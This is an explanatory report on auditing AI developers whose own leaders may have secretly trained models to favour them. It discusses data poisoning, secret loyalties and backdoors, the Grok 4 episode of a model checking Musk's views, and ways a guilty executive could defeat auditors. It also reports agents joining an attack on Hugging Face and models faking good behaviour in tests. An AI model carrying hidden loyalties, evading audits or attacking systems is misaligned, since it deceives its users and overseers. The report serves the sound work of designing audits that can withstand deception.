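# External audits of AI developers when the company's leaders are the suspects

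## How an audit changes when a company's leaders are the suspects

In an external audit, outsiders compare an organisation's claims with the evidence and report the result to people who rely on it. Audits of AI developers are newer and much narrower than the familiar audits of company accounts. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, write that a developer usually commissions an outside group to test one property of a model, such as its ability to carry out cyberattacks or its tendency to scheme, and obtains security certificates for its systems. At the end of 2025, they saw little evidence of outside checks that covered the company's governance or the controls on its own staff.

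Most auditing work assumes that the company's leaders want the truth to come out, or at least will not sabotage the search for it. An audit is harder when the chief executive or a few senior colleagues may have had hidden behaviour built into a model, because the auditor then depends for evidence on the people with the most reason to withhold it.

### How developers make a model

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they determine how the model behaves. No programmer writes out that behavior line by line, so an inspector cannot simply read the weights to see what the model will do.

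Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model through text, often trillions of word fragments, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Post-training comes later and is much smaller. Staff use curated examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers to shape its conduct, including its tone, its refusals and whose instructions it follows. Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training, and usually records how well the model performed at each. To deploy the model, somebody approves a checkpoint for release and the company puts it into service.

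An insider could alter the model's conduct at any of these points. In *AI Integrity*, a report for American policymakers, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider tampering with training data the main danger. Much pretraining data is public, so an outsider may try to tamper with it, but has little control over whether the changes survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Post-training data is mostly private, so changing it generally takes inside access. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet it less strictly than text from the internet. Someone could also deploy different weights from the ones the company tested. To rule these things out, an auditor would want data lineage, the record of where each piece of training data came from, who changed it and which training run used it.

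### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately trained into a model, without disclosing it, to advance the interests of a particular person or body. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term "principal" for the person or body the model serves, and lists AI company executives and hostile states among the possible principals.

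Both the secrecy and the intention behind a secret loyalty matter. If a developer publishes a specification under which its model favours the developer's own products, customers can object or leave, and regulators can act. Kwon and colleagues therefore think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties. A secretly loyal model also differs from one that picks up bad aims in training by accident, because it has a principal, the person or group it serves. An investigator can start by listing the people who stood to gain and were in a position to give the order, then compare how the model treats them with how it treats similar people. It is less clear how much this helps an auditor. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that detection improved once auditors knew the principal but stayed low overall.

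Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two dimensions along which Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty shows. At the narrow end, it shows only under a single condition that the culprit chose in advance. At the broad end, the model continually assesses the context for itself. Action breadth is the range of things the model may do once the loyalty is active, from performing one act fixed beforehand to choosing whatever would serve the principal in the situation.

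A model that recommends one particular supplier whenever a certain government office asks about procurement would have a narrow loyalty, both in what triggers it and in what the model then does. A model that advises several ministries and slants its advice on every subject to suit its developer's chief executive would have a loyalty that is broad in both respects. The two call for different kinds of search. Random questions will almost never trigger the procurement model's favouritism, though it is obvious once triggered. Auditors have many chances to observe the ministries' adviser being loyal, but any single piece of advice can pass for a judgement call, so they would need many comparisons to show a slant.

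Researchers don't all use the phrase "secret loyalty" in the same way. Banerjee and Aarne reserve it for the broad kind and call the kind that waits for a trigger a backdoor, while Kwon and colleagues' wider definition covers both. Banerjee and Aarne regard backdoors as already technically feasible and think that models capable of the broad kind may arrive in the near future.

### The Grok 4 case

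The best-known public example of a model deferring to one person comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Shortly after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users saw the model search X, Musk's social network, for his posts before answering questions on contested subjects. The programmer Simon Willison recorded it doing this when he asked about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, though his question didn't mention Musk. Grok 4 displays some of the working text it produces before an answer. According to Fast Company Middle East, the model wrote there that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quoted a similar line from another user's session: "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

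xAI gave its explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. When a user asked "What do you think?", the company said, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. Knowing that it was Grok 4 by xAI, it then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, so as to align itself with the company. xAI adjusted the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and published the details. By 13 July, according to The Decoder (2025), a revised prompt already described the behaviour as contrary to the desired policy and promised a fix to the underlying model.

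Outsiders differed on how to explain the episode. Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended it. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the most plausible explanation was that the model took such questions as requests for xAI's or Musk's opinions. Kellogg, of the software company Icertis, thought the behaviour seemed "baked into the core" of the model and could not see how that had happened. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* carried Ringer's and Kellogg's comments.

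The Grok 4 case shows what conduct in favour of a principal can look like from outside, but it does not establish intent. It may not be an instance of secret loyalty at all, since that requires somebody to have deliberately trained the model to favour the principal, and Grok 4 displayed its searches to anyone who looked. An order from the company's leaders or an accident of how the model identifies itself could produce the same searches. The published prompts cannot settle which it was, because the cause may lie in training. The post-training data might settle it, together with any messages between the people who requested that data and the people who made it.

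### What an ordinary audit takes for granted

In an ordinary audit, management supplies the records, names the staff to interview, agrees on the scope and receives the report. This is reasonable because managers know where the records are, and a hostile audit of an honest company wastes a lot of money.

Accountants have long known that senior managers can use their authority to bypass the controls that bind everyone else, a problem they call management override. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, discusses it at length in its standard on fraud, *AS 2401*. Under that standard, management is responsible for the controls that are supposed to prevent and detect fraud, but also has "a unique ability to perpetrate fraud" because it can manipulate the records itself, direct employees to take part, or set aside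 controls that otherwise appear to work. Under the *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), issued by the international standard-setter, the IAASB, auditors must take into account that they are more likely to miss a fraud by management than one by an employee. The revised standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

Banerjee and Aarne likewise argue that senior leaders at AI developers often have authority to override security controls, can justify unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that ought to catch them. They cite Enron, the blood-testing company Theranos and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents. These cases are good evidence that executives sometimes deceive the people who check them, but they all come from outside AI, so they give little indication of how often an AI executive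 would.

Researchers disagree about how much of the danger comes from leaders. Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states first and consider insiders moderately likely culprits, including junior engineers with access to the training data. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might seize power, ranks the leaders of AI projects first as a source of secret loyalties. They differ partly because they consider different periods. Forethought is concerned with AI far more capable than that of 2025, and worries most about companies where obedient AI systems have replaced employees who might have objected.

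Each of the four assumptions fails in its own way once a leader is the suspect.

The records may be false, and financial auditors rarely authenticate documents, as the PCAOB concedes, and are not trained as experts in doing so. But genuine records can also mislead, and at an AI developer this may be the bigger problem. Many of the safeguards that Banerjee and Aarne recommend are meant to prevent or detect unauthorised changes. For example, several people must approve a release, and a digital fingerprint of the weights in service must match that of the approved checkpoint. If the chief executive ordered a secret loyalty built into the model before approval, the signatures are real and the fingerprints match, because the approved checkpoint already contains the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", which rules out a secret change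 even if the chief executive authorised it.

Interviews can fail just as easily. Management can send the auditor to engineers who know nothing of the order, and whose honest answers will be of no use. Several people may also tell the same false story, and the PCAOB warns that such collusion can lead an auditor who has done everything properly to accept false evidence as persuasive. An earlier text of the PCAOB's rules also had auditors collect written statements about fraud from management, and the IAASB's revision keeps a section on such statements, but they are very weak evidence when they come from a suspect. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive could give the order to an AI workforce without any other human knowing, so the auditor would have no witnesses to find.

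An AI developer has more freedom to limit the scope of an audit than a company facing a financial audit. AS 2401 requires financial auditors to do specific work to address the risk of management override, including examining accounting entries and adjustments for signs of manipulation. Gomez and colleagues describe standards and evaluation methods for AI as still nascent, and a developer that commissions an evaluation can negotiate what the evaluator will see. It may offer only black-box access, which lets the evaluator send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access, which lets the evaluator examine and run experiments on the weights and the model's internal activity, is a larger concession, and access to the training data is a further one. An executive with something to hide may cite security to justify a scope limitation, a restriction that keeps an auditor from evidence needed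 for a conclusion. An honest executive may do the same, because deeper technical access does raise the risk of a leak, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, and an outsider cannot tell the two refusals apart.

Under the IAASB's standard, auditors raise matters of fraud with management, and with the board or its equivalent, at appropriate times throughout the work. If the chief executive is the suspect, discussing fraud with management warns the suspect and may reveal which datasets the auditor has requested and which engineers have talked. The obvious remedy is to report to the board alone. Internal auditors do report directly to the board, but Gomez and colleagues repeat a doubt from earlier research about whether auditors can stay independent inside fast-moving companies led by their founders.

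AS 2401 tells auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. When a leader is under suspicion, each piece of evidence has to meet a stricter test, which is whether it would look different if the chief executive were guilty. A signed assurance or an interview with someone the chief executive picked would look the same. A copy of the training data might look different if it left the company's control before anyone thought of tampering with it.

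### A fictional developer

The later calculations use a fictional developer where 200 engineers have access to post-training. The chief executive has ordered that the model be made secretly loyal, and 5 of the engineers (one in 40) know about the order. The post-training data contains 1,000,000 examples, of which 250 (one in 4,000) are suspect, meaning they are there because of the order.

The numbers are illustrative, but the 250 is based on research by Anthropic, cited by Banerjee and Aarne, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of quite different sizes. Those documents were part of a large training corpus, so the result does not show that 250 post-training examples would be enough to instil loyalty to a chief executive, but it does give reason to worry about a small number of them. The fictional figures also do not show whether an auditor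 would recognise a suspect example on reading it.

### Four views and six questions

Opinion on what to do about such a company falls into four broad views.

- **Access by agreement.** Developers should let auditors in voluntarily, for instance as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.
- **Audits designed to withstand deception.** The auditor should plan from the start for leaders who lie, and rely on evidence that they cannot alter or select.
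- **Access compelled by law.** A company whose leaders are guilty will not agree to a searching audit, so somebody must have the power to require one.
- **Scepticism about deep access.** Opening up the weights, the data and the staff costs too much in security and money, or proves too little, to be worth it.

Six questions divide them:

1. How much more do auditors find when they have the weights and the training data than when they can only question the model?
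2. Can training records bind the developer that keeps them? One proposal is the cryptographic commitment, a short published value that fixes a record's contents without revealing them, so that later changes show.
3. Will engineers who know of an order tell an auditor about it, and under what protection?
4. Who chooses and pays the auditor? Auditor capture, the drift towards serving the audited company's interests, is the worry that Enron's collapse made famous.
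5. Can inspectors reach a sound conclusion about an organisation that is actively concealing things, as UN inspectors tried to do in Iraq?
6. If the auditor does find evidence against the chief executive, who is there to receive it, and what can they do?

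## The case for access by agreement with the company

The simplest way to get an auditor into an AI developer is for the developer to invite one. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer do so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. Each company would give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged the same on 12 September, according to the newsletter thezvi. Late that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document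 that lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Reuters noted that it did not set out how to conduct the evaluations.

### Why start with an invitation

The obvious advantage of an agreement is speed, because it doesn't require a new law. About a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

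The expertise is also scarce. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, for instance when a model fakes good behaviour. METR is part of both companies' programmes, and a government inspectorate would probably have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

Access by agreement also helps a company protect its secrets. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. So it shows the material to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The public learns more than it otherwise would, and rivals do not see the sensitive details.

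An invited evaluator may also learn more from the staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. An engineer who sees the evaluator as a colleague will mention things in casual conversation that an investigator with a subpoena would have to know to ask for.

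Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies scheming in models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The same argument applies to secret loyalties, because the evidence of how one got into a model is in the data and the earlier checkpoints.

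Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is partly apt because a resident examiner learns how the business normally runs and can notice departures from it. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of settled process, whereas METR has six people who must keep up with an employee's volume of documents while designing their own tests. Gyges objects more fundamentally that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, a power banks don't have over their supervisors.

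### What invited evaluators have produced

Evaluators invited by AI companies have published criticism of those companies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions made it weak evidence about overall risk. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models, although no law required them to take part.

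A summer pilot at OpenAI was also productive, though on tighter terms. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions. The researchers were escorted on the premises, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose whether it had. OpenAI said it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

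The investigation of the Hugging Face incident comes closest to showing how invited access works when a company has something embarrassing to explain. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood visited OpenAI, which first planned on two days but ended up hosting them for six, over three visits. Reuters reported that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' activity only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. METR's report of 26 August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the evaluation had joined the attack. The public got this substantial finding about a serious failure within weeks.

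However, there was so much evidence that the investigators "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated significantly below those of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes that admission, along with a post by one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Three people with six days on site were also poorly placed to establish that the final set of transcripts was complete. They had noticed some gaps, but any that someone had carefully hidden would have been harder to notice.

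OpenAI also redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave. They also said that while drafting, editing and redacting, they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident. This matters for access by agreement in general, because evaluators who depend on future invitations have a reason to be lenient even when nobody asks them to be.

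### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

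Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

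Neither reply really contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and one of Reuters' sources said the company's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. OpenAI's position depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract of the kind developers already use, which can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Another person with experience of such dealings said what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. In those cases, the evaluator may have to publish its conclusion without the evidence for it.

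In September evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. METR also wrote that month that outsiders running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

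### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters, they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the neural network). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

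These terms are the top tier of three. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The top tier adds the employee-like access, and so far only METR is in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic also has an early-stage arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face.

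METR has kept publishing since. Its *Updates* lists reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of the August risk report, although METR was already producing such reviews before it had the laptops.

### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its subject as subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Transluce's stay is six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR's first assignment concerns a single run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and rewards for success adjust its weights. Goodfire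 specialises in the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will assess | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged subversion, whether tough tests bring it out, whether models have tried it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, behaviour those systems flagged, and researchers who can explain the context |
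| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests may have missed | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training tests of alignment | Selected models, the tests and their results, supporting data, safety documents, and researchers who can explain the context |
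| Goodfire | Training runs, which it will help to monitor and debug by analysing model internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

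Critics immediately said that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, called the scopes very narrow and noted that nobody would have access to the company's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported her comments and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat from the pledge.

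The critics are right about the facts. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. As thezvi observed, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the first job Amodei had given embedded evaluators. The programme may still grow. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results inform release decisions. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed to a broader look at monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

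### If the signatories were the suspects

Suppose the chief executive of the fictional developer had signed these terms after ordering a secret loyalty that 5 of the 200 engineers know about.

Access like an employee's would then be less useful than it sounds, because the other 195 engineers already have it and know nothing about what is being hidden. Anthropic's terms give METR the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, and a chief executive with something to hide would hide it from those teams. METR's staff might still find what the teams had missed, since they are skilled and have no boss at the company to please, but the access alone would show them nothing that the chief executive hadn't also let those teams see.

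The questions auditors are assigned are also a problem. OpenAI describes Apollo's task as finding out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. But a model secretly loyal to the chief executive carries out the intentions of the person in charge. Part of Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI examined whether models came to favour the preferences of whatever grades them over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. That is sensible to study when the leadership is honest, but it doesn't help an auditor who suspects the leaders. Apollo might find a secret loyalty by chance while looking for subversion, because concealment can look similar in both cases, but none of the four assignments is to find out whom the model favours.

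The limits Anthropic sets have innocent reasons and would exist at an honest company, but some of them could keep important evidence from METR. METR would be most likely to catch the model that favours one supplier when a certain government office asks about procurement by reading that office's own conversations with it, but those are customer data. An executive could also run the matter through the company's lawyers and claim privilege for the messages an auditor most wants, and METR could protest but not read them. Keeping the architecture secret probably does less harm, since a loyalty lies in the weights, though METR may have to run its experiments through Anthropic's tools.

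The two agreements differ most on contact with staff. Under Anthropic's terms, an engineer who knows of the order can walk over to the METR desk, and the company has told her that talking to METR is part of her job. Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. That rule is a nuisance when the company is honest, but a guilty chief executive could use it to learn which of his five accomplices had contacted Apollo. He could also fill the approved list from the 195.

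The suspect also benefits from the volume of data. The fictional developer has 1,000,000 post-training examples. Six evaluators, each reading for 40 hours a week and spending 30 seconds on each example, would need about 35 weeks to read them all, which is longer than either of the fixed-length stays at OpenAI. In practice they would delegate the reading to AI agents, as the Hugging Face investigators did. If those agents ran on the developer's own model, the model under suspicion would be reviewing the evidence about itself.

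METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report summarised the evidence Anthropic had cited, including test results, the observed behaviour of deployed models and information about safeguards. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. It has better access now, but the developer still controls much of what it sees.

The publication terms remain the most useful when a company's leaders are the suspects. If METR found evidence against Anthropic's leaders, they could not veto the report, and if they redacted its important findings, METR could say publicly that it disagreed. Apollo has the right to explain the limits of its work. These rights make it riskier for a guilty executive to hide evidence, because people will ask about an unexplained gap in a report. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold evidence simply because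 it is unfavourable, but a suspect would give a different reason for withholding it.

A suspect could also end the arrangement. Throwing METR out after such a public commitment would hurt Anthropic and raise suspicion. Letting a short pilot expire is much easier. Transluce's lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, and a company could decline to renew them without giving a reason.

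## The case for audits designed to withstand deception

The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI could work well as long as the companies are honest. Some researchers would judge an audit by whether it would still reach the right answer if the company lied.

Audits should be designed to withstand deception even if most developers are honest. An audit that depends on the company's honesty will give a clean report to both an honest company and a skilful liar, so readers can't tell the two apart. If the audit could have caught the liar, a clean report is evidence that the company is honest, which benefits honest companies too.

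### Looking beyond the model's answers

Much of the argument goes back to Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024). In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, they pointed out that outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access, and they described what auditors could do with greater access.

Black-box tests can show that a fault exists, but they can't show that a model has none, because nobody can try every possible input. Casper and colleagues describe these tests as unreliable for finding backdoors. A developer that knows the test questions can also change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault.

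White-box access lets auditors search in a more directed way. They can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the model, and use the results to look for inputs that cause bad behaviour. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a dormant ability comes back, or look for particular concepts in its internal activity.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If nothing in the model's internal activity reveals whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of balanced answers. This method would be less useful for showing that a model isn't loyal to its developer's chief executive. Almost any frontier model will have learned who that person is from ordinary text, so the auditor would find a representation of them whether or not the model was loyal.

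"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the material around the model: its training data, source code, documentation and settings, details of its deployment, and the results of the company's own tests. Auditors can't test the model with this material, but it can help them trace a problem to somebody's deliberate choice, which matters when the leaders are suspects. An auditor with only the model's weights might establish that the model favours the chief executive, but not that he wanted it to.

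Auditors still have reason to query the AI system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself, and the results reflect how it would behave in practice. That holds only if the company lets the auditor query the same system it gives everyone else.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that calls for independent audits of frontier developers. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he and more than 30 researchers and governance experts published a framework at the same time. The framework's four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

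| Level | Duration | Access | Reliance on the company's word | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Heavy. The auditor takes most statements at face value | Tests of one system revealed no glaring problem |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some view of model internals, samples of training logs and data, records of decisions, staff interviews | Partial. Direct evidence carries most of the weight, but the auditor assumes that samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and staff followed the release procedure |
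| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, authority to examine anything | Low. The auditor checks every important claim, but assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | No training run above an agreed size went undisclosed |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Level 3 access, plus records that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Minimal. The auditor assumes that the company will take any chance to cheat | The company is complying, even allowing for fairly small hidden training runs |

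Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likened level 1 to the outside evaluations that developers already used. The recommendation is modest because the higher levels are hard to reach. In January the group thought that, with enough investment, level 2 could be practicable by mid-2026, level 3 possibly by early 2027 and level 4 possibly by late 2027. They estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and that levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year, though these figures are very uncertain.

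Neither recommended level, 1 or 2, suits a company whose leaders are suspects. Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge that audits at these levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. METR's work at Anthropic partly resembles level 3 because it is continuous and gives METR access close to an employee's, but Anthropic's exclusions prevent METR from examining everything it wants to.

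Even a level 3 audit might miss what the fictional chief executive did. Level 3 auditors look for undisclosed training runs partly by accounting for the company's computing power, but he put his 250 examples into the post-training run that everybody knew about, so the computing records would look normal. The auditors would have a better chance with the training data, internal messages and interviews, all of which they can access at level 3. According to the framework, level 3 audits can detect most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception that involves collusion or tampering with the monitoring. The chief executive and his five engineers are colluding, and an auditor wouldn't know how sophisticated they are without catching them.

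The main obstacle to level 4 is establishing that nothing important is missing from the records, as well as that they are genuine. Even a small unrecorded act can matter a great deal, such as switching off a safeguard or carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Researchers hope to account for all of a company's computing power and to prove mathematically which training produced which model, but the most promising proofs still take too much computation to be practical at scale. The checks also have to run continuously, because a company can change a model minutes after the auditor has examined it.

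Another difficulty at level 4, long familiar to arms-control inspectors, is that the information auditors most need is often what the company most wants to protect. Software can let an auditor test a model without either party revealing its secrets to the other. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Level 4 also calls for several audit teams selected independently of one another, which requires no new technology. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the public letter evaluators issued in September, asks companies to host several evaluation organisations and to let them reveal where their conclusions differ. To deceive all of them, a leader would have to tell a consistent story to groups that can compare what they have learned.

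An auditor at any level needs a definite claim to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around a developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. A guilty executive would prefer a vague claim, such as that the company takes integrity seriously. The auditor should ask him to sign a statement that evidence could contradict, namely that nobody has trained any of the company's models to favour a person or organisation without disclosing it. Signing would not prove the statement true, but it would give the auditor a specific claim to try to disprove.

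### Davidson's three plans

An audit also depends on what the developer has protected and recorded beforehand. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson describes three possibilities in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought labels a rough research note.

Under Plan A, the company prevents anyone from swapping the weights or prompt of a widely used model. It audits the trained model with black-box and white-box methods. It also keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, so that it can filter out harmful data before training or use the record in later audits. Plan B omits the data record, and Plan C includes only the audits.

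Davidson suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C. If he is right, better auditing methods would not help much, because a culprit could deploy a model that no auditor had seen. He considers preventing this purely a security problem.

Plan B would stop the swap, but Davidson doubts that it would be enough in the long run. If there are no data records, a culprit can choose any activation condition, and the auditor must find the hidden behaviour by examining the finished model. He would therefore use Plan B only while a company builds Plan A. Some of the research he proposes would test this judgement, for instance by giving the auditors more computing power or letting them test for one specific hidden goal. He would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B and 40% into Plan A, because companies may have got no further than Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

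Davidson also wrote that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Four months later, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reported low detection rates, which give less reason for confidence, at least about narrow loyalties. But the paper also found that monitoring the training data reliably identified the planted samples, which supports Davidson's preference for Plan A.

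However, the company is the defender in all three plans. Davidson's note is about attacks by foreign powers, employees and misaligned AI systems. If the chief executive is the culprit, he also runs the defence. He can approve a swap, choose which model the auditors see and decide what goes into the tamper-proof record. Plan A would be useful against him only if somebody he doesn't control holds or checks each part of it.

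### What the auditor should ask for

An auditor investigating a company's suspected leaders needs the parts of Plan A, most of the outside-the-box material, and evidence about who gave which orders. The company will refuse to provide some of this. Brundage et al. propose that auditors treat a refusal as evidence against the company if it can't adequately justify refusing. This only partly helps because a guilty executive can usually give a plausible security reason.

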